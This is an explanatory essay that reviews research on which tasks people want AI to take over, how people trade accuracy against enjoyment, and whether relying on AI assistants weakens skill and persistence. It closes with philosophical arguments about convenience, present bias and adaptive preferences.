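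A wish to keep a task matters most when AI could take it over. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether "exposed" tasks, which current or near-future AI could plausibly perform or greatly speed up, are more or less meaningful than other tasks. It counts tasks as exposed if they score above the 75th percentile on an existing index that matches AI patents to descriptions of work.

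Their human ratings came from the same 202 workers and 171 tasks that Ghia and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent. Workers rated each task on 33 statements about topics such as creativity, happiness, freedom and relationships. To cover more of the economy, the researchers also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, rate 10,131 tasks in the role of a worker in each occupation.

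The main analysis uses the model's ratings to compare 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, all of them done mostly on a computer. Exposed tasks scored higher for novelty and creativity, happiness, and freedom in how to do the work. Less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection.

When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the workers' ratings, they found the same pattern for every quality except creativity, six of the seven. Workers' own ratings therefore give some support to the claim that AI threatens happy and self-directed work, but the evidence about creative work depends on a language model's estimates of how workers feel. The model's ratings also varied less than people's and were more optimistic in some sectors.

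Exposure does not mean that AI has replaced anyone, or that it will do the enjoyable part. For example, one exposed task for art directors is working out a basic layout. An assistant might produce the layout, or it might resize images while the art director tries out ideas. Patents also show what inventors have worked on, which may differ from what employers buy.

Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts which of workers' tasks AI could already do. The experts' answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with which tasks workers wanted AI to do, so AI was not especially good at the work people most wanted to give up. The experts were judging the systems of early 2025. Assistants have since become far more capable, so AI's limitations now protect fewer of the tasks that people enjoy.

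### How much accuracy would people trade for enjoyment?

Sometimes AI would do a task better, but a person would enjoy doing it. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, put this choice to 800 people in the United States. In the first experiment, 200 participants acted as managers and assigned each of a series of projects to either an AI or a human worker. For each project, they saw the human's expected accuracy minus the AI's (from −35 to 35 points) and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work (from −100, much less, to 100, much more).

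The researchers described the choices with a logistic model:

*probability of choosing the human = σ(a + b × accuracy difference + c × enjoyment)*

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 50% and higher numbers giving higher probabilities. The constant *a* is any general leaning towards the human or the AI, while *b* and *c* are the weights people gave to accuracy and enjoyment. The estimates were about 0.09 for *b* and 0.03 for *c*, so both accuracy and enjoyment affected people's choices.

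If the AI is 10 points more accurate, the total in the brackets falls by about 0.9, and enjoyment has to add that much back. Dividing *b* by *c* gives what the researchers call the exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. It was 3.46 before rounding, so about 35 points of enjoyment made up for the AI's 10-point advantage in accuracy.

People gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project than to giving someone a pleasant one. The exchange rate, which is lower when enjoyment counts for more, was 3.01 when the worker would like the project less than their usual work and 4.05 when they would like it more.

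In the second experiment, another 600 people also learned whether the stakes were low, medium or high. The exchange rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes. To make up for a 10-point disadvantage, the human needed about 30 points of enjoyment at low stakes and 61 at high stakes. People cared less about enjoyment as the stakes rose, but still took it into account.

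Collins and colleagues gave the same decisions to 21 language models, 40 times each. When the instructions did not mention stakes, 13 models had exchange rates that differed significantly from people's, and eight of those gave enjoyment less weight. Every model gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, but most changed far more than people did. From low to high stakes, people's exchange rate rose by about 3 points and the typical model's by about 18. Compared with people, 17 models gave enjoyment more weight at low stakes, and 19 gave it less at high stakes. At high stakes, five always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. A company that let one of these models assign its work might therefore find that staff enjoyment counted for a lot on trivial projects and for little or nothing on important ones.

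The figure of 3.46 depends on the scale, and nobody knows how much enjoyment one point represents, so it isn't a general measure of how much people would give up for enjoyment. Participants were also deciding for an imaginary worker who would otherwise be doing another task, and they faced neither the boredom nor the consequences of mistakes. People might choose differently for their own work, and in a hobby the accuracy of the result may hardly matter.

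### What the averages leave out

Nearly all of these answers are hypothetical. People imagined an AI or a robot that could do the task, and they may choose differently when an assistant is actually available. The people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed at least knew the technology, since more than half used language models every day. But 62% also had a positive attitude towards AI, so other people might want to keep more tasks for themselves.

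Enjoyment is only one reason to value effort. Campbell and colleagues found that effort can feel meaningful without being enjoyable. Few people enjoy writing to a bereaved friend, and a student may hate the algebra exercises that help them learn. Someone who used enjoyment to decide what to automate would hand over both. Ray and colleagues looked at meaning separately and found that people were somewhat less keen to automate activities that Americans found meaningful, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

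People also disagree about tasks of the same kind. In personal finance, they wanted AI to do everything in 17.0% of ratings and nothing in 18.7%, but the average of 2.07 doesn't show this split. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the five tasks in the area, but only about 58 people rated each task, too few to compare them reliably.

A single task can combine work that people love with work they would gladly skip. One of the survey's 45 tasks was designing a personal game, described as coming up with ideas, implementing mechanics or creating prototypes. A hobbyist who loves designing levels and one who enjoys the puzzle of programming might both want AI to do "a moderate amount" of this, but the first would want it to do the programming and the second would want it to design the levels.

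## Does using an assistant weaken skill and persistence?

People can keep a task for themselves only if they are still able to do it and willing to try. Researchers have tested whether AI weakens that ability or willingness, mostly by letting people use it and then taking it away. In most of these experiments, people who had relied on AI for answers did worse on their own than people who had never had it. The losses were often modest, and researchers usually measured them immediately afterwards. People who asked for hints or explanations generally did about as well as those without AI, and in one experiment students who could use AI learned more.

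### Performance, loss and missed learning

AI may improve someone's work only while they have access to it. It may also cause people to lose skills they had, which is called deskilling, or keep beginners from acquiring those skills.

Suppose a student solves nine out of ten algebra problems with an assistant and five without it. She may have solved only five before she ever used an assistant, so the difference doesn't show that she has lost skill. Researchers need her earlier score to detect deskilling, and the scores of similar students who practised alone to detect missed learning. If she solved five at the start and those students now solve seven, she has probably missed some learning without losing any skill.

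Workplace research mostly measures how well people perform while they have help. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support staff whose software suggested replies. After two months, new staff who had the software from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour. Staff without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. The researchers avoid calling this a learning curve because people may simply have been following the suggestions.

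AI help can also make some people's work worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment with support staff at the Chinese company Alibaba. With AI, ratings rose most for the staff whom customers had previously rated lowest. Staff with the highest previous ratings did worse with AI, and their customers were more likely to return with the same problem.

### Why harder practice can teach more

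Some ways of practising feel slow and difficult but lead to better long-term learning. Psychologists call these "desirable difficulties". *Dealing with Desirable Difficulties* (de Bruin, 2023) gives the example of students who quiz themselves instead of rereading a textbook. Rereading makes a page familiar, which is easy to mistake for knowing it, while a quiz makes students recall the answer. In another example, students learning to recognise lung diseases on X-rays learn more from seeing the diseases in mixed order than from studying every example of one disease before moving on to the next. With a mixed set, they have to work out which disease each X-ray shows, as a doctor would.

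Students often avoid these methods because they take effort as a sign that they are learning badly. De Bruin cites a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies and found a correlation of −0.355 between how much effort students put in and how much they thought they had learned. A hard method also seems less worth the effort when an easier one is available, and a student with an assistant open always has an easier one. This is a problem for training on human approval, since a student who rates a hint just after struggling with it may well underrate it.

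These impressions can change as students keep using a difficult method, because it starts to feel easier and they notice that it works. But difficulty helps only when the effort goes into what the student is trying to learn.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three randomised experiments. In the first, people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" would get the answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers. People could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping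 as a measure of giving up.

The table shows how people did on the last three problems of each experiment, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% after using AI; 74% without AI | 20% after using AI; 11% without AI |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% after using AI; 77% without AI | 10% after using AI; 7% without AI |
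| Reading | 168 | 76% after using AI; 89% without AI | 8% after using AI; 1% without AI |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could solve three by copying its answers. The AI group therefore lost only 6 of its 191 members, while the comparison group lost 43 of 163. This removed many of the weakest people from the comparison group but not from the AI group, so part of the 17-point gap may have existed before anyone used AI.

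The researchers recognised this problem and ran a second, larger experiment to fix it. Everyone took a short test of easy fractions before the AI appeared, which the researchers used to decide whom to leave out. The groups lost similar shares of people (about 12% and 13%). The comparison group also got a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to six points, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The three-point difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

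The instructions may have widened even this smaller gap. In the second experiment, the researchers strongly encouraged only the comparison group to use pen and paper and take their time. In the third, which used SAT-style questions about short texts, they again encouraged only the comparison group to take their time. The AI group did skip significantly more often in that experiment, though the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

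People who used the assistant may have solved fewer problems because they had less practice than the comparison group, or because they were less willing to try. These explanations are hard to separate because skipped problems also counted as unsolved. In the second experiment, extra skipping could account for up to half of the gap in problems solved. The results don't show that people forgot how to do fractions, which would be surprising after about 15 minutes. And someone who skips a problem in an online study that pays a flat $3.40 has not necessarily become less persistent at things they care about.

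How people used the AI seems to have mattered. After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used the AI. Once the AI was taken away, those who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the comparison group.

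However, people chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have preferred hints. The 37 people who said they had not used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the comparison group, although both groups had worked on their own throughout. Most likely, the 37 were more able or more motivated to begin with, and the easy test at the start did not reveal it. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated from the start.

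### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

An experiment in a Turkish high school avoids much of this difficulty because the researchers decided who would get hints. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two maths chatbots based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One was an open chatbot much like ChatGPT. The other was a guided tutor that was instructed to give hints but not the whole answer, and it had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

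Nearly 1,000 students took part in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops. Each class practised with either the open chatbot, the guided tutor, or only books and notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so they had more reason to try than people paid a flat fee to solve fraction problems.

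The first row below gives the average scores of students without AI, and the other rows add the effects Bastani and colleagues estimated for each chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guided tutor, which gave hints, more than doubled practice scores, but its users did about as well on the exam as classmates with textbooks. The hints therefore seem to have prevented the harm, but they did not make students better at maths.

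Students who used the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they actually had. Research on desirable difficulties would predict these misjudgments, which make students' own reports a poor way to find out whether an assistant helps them learn.

Bastani and colleagues believe that students used the open chatbot as a "crutch". The most common message they sent it was "What is the answer?" But the chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, so it may also have taught them mistakes. The researchers checked whether students did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem the chatbot tended to get wrong. Its faulty reasoning made little difference, which supports the crutch explanation. However, the estimated loss on problems it always got right was also too small to distinguish from chance, so its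 errors may have contributed to the lower exam scores.

Current assistants rarely make mistakes in school algebra. This removes one source of harm, but it also makes copying a more reliable way to finish homework.

### Developers learning something new

Adults also have to learn at work, often while trying to finish something. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two short Python programming tasks. The tasks required Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half the developers had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, was told to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

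The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where the research took place. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

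Surprisingly, AI did not make the developers significantly faster. Some spent several minutes composing a single question. AI did help them finish, since all 26 developers with it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. Four people had the assistant write everything and pasted in the result. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%. Four people who wrote code but repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix it scored the lowest, at 24%, and were also the slowest.

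These groups are too small to establish which habit is best. The results do suggest that people can still learn when an assistant writes code for them, and that someone can stay busy with an assistant for half an hour and learn very little.

In an early trial for the study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If researchers cannot do this in other online studies, their "no AI" groups may include many AI users, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller.

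### Do doctors find less on their own?

The developers had never used Trio, so they had no skill in it to lose. The best-known evidence about people who already have a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. It takes over part of a task these doctors have practised for years, though it is not a general-purpose assistant.

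*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). After the researchers allowed for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

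A fall of six percentage points matters to patients. But the comparison was not randomised, and according to the review, the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

The doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI can make doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it (cited in Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Each of these doctors had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lapse in attention seems at least as likely as forgetting.

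A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least five millimetres.

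| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the best estimate was a 7% fall in the odds of finding a polyp, but the data were compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A modest loss remains possible, although one as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely.

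Both results could be right. The Polish doctors had the software on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little reason to change how they searched.

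The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Doctors judged the size of polyps by eye. The last phase came about 17 months after the first, on average, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in it. They might have improved over that time anyway, so steady results could mean they learned less than they otherwise would have.

Other studies are also reassuring but no more conclusive. Pedersen and colleagues describe observational research by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both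 the Polish and the Norwegian research, told Lenharo that more studies were needed to confirm that deskilling occurs.

### People who improved with AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to test whether support staff had learned from the replies the software suggested. During the outages, staff who had used the software for three months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, but those who had used it for only a month were little faster.

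This improvement occurred only among people who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month with the software. The researchers think these people learned by trying unfamiliar replies and seeing how customers responded. Someone who never tried recapping the customer's problem, for example, would not discover that customers liked it.

The evidence is rather noisy. Failures were rare and did not happen at random. The time saved seemed larger during them than when the software was working, which suggests that the chats themselves were different. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether staff solved the problem. Workers in other jobs have not always kept their gains. Shen and Tamkin mention a study that compared AI to an exoskeleton after finding that consultants could do more technical work with it but lost this advantage without it.

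An experiment with 211 American undergraduates provides stronger evidence that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone took a test soon afterwards, then returned about a week later for another test and a new essay on the same topic, both without AI.

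Students who had been free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. Their first essays were hardly better than the other group's, but their second essays, which they wrote alone, were significantly better in style and relevance.

Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the work more. About half of those who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work for them. This last group wrote better essays only while they had AI.

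Both essays in the experiment were on the same topic, so the second may have been better because students knew more about carbon capture, not because they had become better writers. Students with AI also broke the rules more often during the first test, though this explains only a small part of their advantage. The gains tended to be larger for students who already had good grades, so an assistant could widen the gap between them and their classmates.

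### Does the user still do the work?

The obvious explanation for most of these results is that people learn from work they do themselves. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to measure this with 124 people who solved logic puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. They practised for 20 minutes between two short tests without AI. During practice, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal an object's position, for a small points penalty.

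People in all three groups tended to get faster. Those without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The difference between cheap help and no help was statistically too weak for most researchers to count as significant. Wu and colleagues found a clearer pattern, which was that people who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more. Once they accounted for this time, the number of requests made no difference.

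Here too, people chose how long to try before asking, and enjoying the puzzles may have led some of them both to try for longer and to learn more. The same doubt applies to the developers who asked about concepts and the undergraduates who asked for explanations. Bastani and colleagues provide the best evidence that the kind of help matters, because their students did not choose between the open chatbot and the guided tutor. Even that evidence is limited, because the tutor was more accurate as well as less likely to give answers.

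The support staff who followed AI suggestions most closely were the ones who improved, which seems to contradict this explanation. However, they still ran each conversation and saw how it turned out, and the suggestions were examples of what they needed to learn to say. By contrast, a student who copies "x = 4" learns nothing about how to find x. If the assistant shows every step, the student could learn from the steps, but only by reading them.

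People also don't have to do all the work themselves. The undergraduates wrote less, read more and learned more about their topics. If the purpose had been to practise drafting an essay, the same division of labour might have served them badly. People seem to need to do the part of the task that builds the skill they want. Someone who makes games at weekends could let an assistant draw all the artwork and still get better at programming. But if the assistant found every bug, they would probably get worse at debugging, or at least stop improving.

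Giving up is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort begins to feel excessive. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. They did not test either idea directly. People may instead have given up because they were annoyed to lose a useful tool, or because they saw no point in working out sums that a chatbot had been solving for them a minute earlier. The comparison group lost a sidebar of worked examples, but that was a much smaller loss, so the comparison does not rule out these explanations.

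### Years of use, recovery and transfer

The experiments with assistants lasted minutes or hours, or at most a few sessions over a school term, while many people now use one every day. Small losses could add up, as Liu and colleagues fear, or people could learn when to do things for themselves. Older technology offers some evidence about the long run. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a clearer case of deskilling than anything in the research on assistants, although losing a skill does not always leave a person worse off.

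Researchers also know little about whether any lost skill or persistence returns after people stop using AI. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, as did Shen and Tamkin. The Norwegian trial comes closer because it tested doctors after they had stopped using AI. But it did not measure how well they worked without AI during the period of use, so it can't show whether their skill dipped and recovered or never dipped.

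The effect on other skills is equally uncertain. People in these experiments practised one kind of problem and then faced more of the same kind. Research on learned industriousness suggests that rewards for hard work on one task can make people work harder on another, so a habit of taking easy answers might also carry over to other tasks. A student who copies algebra answers might give up sooner on a difficult piano piece. But people might also let an assistant handle their paperwork and still practise the piano as patiently as before.

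Assistants have also changed since most of these experiments. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had to read the task, work out what they didn't understand and put it into words before the chatbot could help. Shen and Tamkin think this taught them something, and expect people to learn even less from agents that don't need such questions. If an agent looked for unfinished work and did it unasked, a beginner would only have to approve the result.

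## If people choose convenience, have they not got what they want?

People who get help from an AI assistant have usually asked for it. Nobody makes a student have her algebra done or a hobbyist have his bug fixed. A defender of convenience can therefore argue as follows:

1. Users freely choose to hand a task to an assistant.
2. People benefit from getting what they freely choose.
3. An assistant that does the task therefore benefits its users.

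The possible loss of skill does not refute this argument. People often knowingly accept drawbacks, and someone may be right to drive to work even though walking would keep her fitter. Users also know things their critics don't, such as how tired they are and what else they have to do that evening.

The second premise can mean two things. On a strong reading, benefiting means getting what one freely chooses, so nobody can freely choose something that leaves them worse off. Anyone who has regretted a purchase has reason to doubt that. On a weaker reading, people's choices are usually the best available evidence of what benefits them. People can still be mistaken about what benefits them, but a critic who wants to overrule a choice needs better evidence than the choice itself.

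Asking people what they want does not always reveal it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares AI agents that learn people's preferences from their choices with agents that learn from what people say. About three-quarters of participants conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices as through statements. Those who preferred to rely on statements expected better results from them, but on average they were wrong. However, an agent that accurately copies someone's choices will also copy the bad ones.

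The first premise also needs qualifying, because people choose from the options in front of them. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots give users an illusion of control. Users can type whatever they like, but they usually get a single finished answer and have to think of the alternatives themselves. If a woman asks for help with a toast for her sister's wedding and accepts the complete one she is given, she hasn't turned down an offer to talk through her memories of her sister. She could have asked for that in one sentence, so the choice is still hers, but it is weaker evidence of what she wants than it seems.

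### Plans that do not survive until Sunday

Suppose a student can spend Sunday evening practising algebra or let an assistant do the exercises. Practising has a value of −5 for her on the day, because it is boring and frustrating, and +8 later, when she understands the subject. Letting the assistant do the exercises has a value of 0. She also has present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now, and counts everything later at half its value.

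*Deciding on Sunday: −5 + (½ × 8) = −1*

*Planning on Saturday: ½ × (−5 + 8) = +1.5*

On Saturday, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she gives each half weight and plans to practise. On Sunday, she feels the effort in full and hands the exercises over. Her decision has changed although she has learned nothing new about algebra, and the same thing may happen every weekend.

If the effort of practising counts as 5, her plan and her choice conflict only when the later benefit is between 5 and 10. If the benefit were 12, she would practise even on Sunday, and if it were 3, she would not plan to practise at all. Filling in an insurance form brings almost no benefit beyond the completed form, so she would want to hand it over on either day. Present bias is therefore no reason to distrust most requests for help with chores.

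An assistant can change what she does without changing what she wants. Suppose she has no assistant, and handing in a blank sheet would earn her a telling-off on Monday worth −4 to her. On Sunday she counts this as −2, which is worse than the −1 for practising, so she practises. Once an assistant can complete the sheet, she can avoid both. The threat of a telling-off used to help her keep to her own plan, much as a cold house once kept Borgmann's family chopping wood.

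Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this kind of conflict can mislead even a well-meaning company. They compare it to a party where a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the guest had finished the salad, a refill would probably have been welcome.

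They model a person browsing online as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to each item and a forward-looking one that decides whether the visit is worthwhile. Three things determine how the visit goes: the average value of an item (*v*), the chance after each item that the person still wants more (*q*), and the chance that an item is so "moreish" that the person carries on automatically (*p*). If spending the same time on something else is worth 1, then on average:

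*items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)*

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the extra ones. Someone with a *q* of 0.8 wants five items on average. If each is worth 2, the results are:

| Chance of carrying on automatically (*p*) | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
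| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

A company that judged its service by the number of items would prefer the third row to the first, although the user would lose most of the benefit. In the last row, the forward-looking self would see that visits do more harm than good and stay away. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly quit. The company in their model wants only to make people happy, but it fails because it assumes that people want whatever they choose to do.

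Developers can misread people's behaviour both on media platforms, which can keep people busy for too long, and with assistants, which may let them finish too soon. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. Each answer may satisfy the learner at the time but hinder their learning.

An assistant cannot tell from the request alone whether this is happening. A second student might have no present bias but gain only 4 from practising, perhaps because she already understands the topic. Practice is worth −5 + 4 = −1 to her as well, so she makes the same request as the first student, but for her it is the right one. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar problem with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A biased user in one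 environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys as a check, for instance by comparing how much time people want to spend on a platform with how much they actually spend. A developer could similarly ask students on Saturday how many exercises they want to do themselves. But shrinking the gap between wishes and behaviour can't be the only aim, because people who never use the service have no gap.

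A defender of convenience can ask why Saturday's preference should count for more than Sunday's. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's real ones. Making a plan on Saturday is easy because the student doesn't have to do the work until Sunday. Someone who has intended for ten years to practise the piano every day, but has hardly touched it, may want to play less than she thinks. In the algebra example, practice is clearly worthwhile because the benefit is set at 8, but a real student and her assistant don't know how large the benefit is.

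Letting an AI system decide in a person's long-term interest also has dangers. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) found that models relied more on their own default biases when they also weighed people's long-term interests than when they represented only what people want now. It warns that a general shift toward weighing long-term interests could give a few AI companies a great deal of power over people's decisions, and could affect some groups worse than others.

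Leaving the problem to the user is not ideal either. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) finds that users must be sufficiently far-sighted to teach a system what they really want by turning down tempting answers, so this would be hard for someone with strong present bias. Deciding in advance is probably easier. If a user tells the assistant on Saturday to give her only hints on Sunday, nobody else has to judge what is good for her.

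Present bias therefore weakens the modest version of the second premise but does not refute it. A choice is poor evidence of benefit when the person would have chosen differently a day earlier, but it is still good evidence when they chose what they had planned.

### Learning not to miss something

People can also stop wanting what they can no longer have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's dislike of the grapes would be a strange reason to keep them from him, since he dislikes them only because he cannot have them. Yet if preferences were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from him would do him no harm.

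The philosopher Richard Holton, in a preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes*, raises two problems with the view that it is right to give people what they want. If people's wants could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so the view couldn't help us choose between policies. It also seems obvious that the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes, however well he coped without them.

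Something similar could happen to a man who used to write long letters and then lets an assistant write them for three years. When he next tries to write one himself, the sentences come slowly, and he decides that letter-writing was always a chore. If a researcher asks whether he misses it, he will truthfully answer no. His answer is weak evidence that he has lost nothing, because losing the skill may have changed his mind.

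Some people who don't miss an activity are unlike the fox. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. If an assistant chose every move for MacIntyre's young chess player, the child might never come to love the game, but no such reaction would be involved. This loss is harder to detect because there is no earlier preference to compare with the present one. Other people drop an activity because they have found something they like better, and they have nothing to regret.

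Adapting to circumstances is often sensible, as Elster recognised. He opened his chapter with the prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for serenity to accept what one cannot change. In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) tries to separate the sensible cases from the troubling ones. He thinks adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they result from covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. Someone who deliberately changes what she wants has decided on the new preference for herself. For example, a woman whose arthritis makes knitting painful might resolve to care less about it and join a choir. On Colburn's account, she may be more autonomous as a result, while the letter-writer is less autonomous.

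A defender of convenience can also apply Elster's argument to a preference for effort, which can be just as adaptive as a preference for ease. Before washing machines, some people took pride in sheets they had scrubbed by hand, and a few may have been making the best of work they could not avoid. Elster's argument therefore gives no general reason to prefer effort, but it does cast doubt on the common inference that if nobody complains, nobody has lost anything. People who still have a skill and have also tried doing without it are better judges than those who lost it years ago.

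### Wanting to want something else

People may also be unhappy with what they want. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires, such as wanting a drug, from desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but does not want to act on the craving. Frankfurt thought that people have free will when the desire they act on is the one they want to act on. By this standard, the unwilling addict lacks free will even if nobody else interferes with his choices.

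Three people might each ask an assistant to write to an old friend. The first wishes she still wanted to write to him herself, the second has thought about it and is glad to be rid of the job, and the third has never thought about it. All three get equally good letters, but the first has something she wishes she hadn't wanted. Defending convenience on the grounds that she got what she wanted overlooks her wish to be the sort of friend who would want to write the letter herself.

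She wants to change what she cares about. She may have no more desire to write the letter next week than she has today, in which case her problem is not present bias and planning ahead would not help her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* connects autonomy with not being "at war with" oneself. She has a mild form of that conflict, since she feels a bit guilty about the letter.

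But it is not obvious that her desire about her desires should take priority, since it is just another desire, and she could have a further desire about that one, and so on without end. Frankfurt gave several answers over the years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he first appealed to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning she feels no "restlessness or resistance" towards them.

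This later answer helps the defence of convenience, because many people use assistants without any unease and so, by Frankfurt's later standard, are doing what they really want. But the fox is also at ease with his opinion of the grapes. If the loss of a skill can change what people want, it can probably also remove their unease about wanting it, so how far we can trust their satisfaction depends on how it came about.

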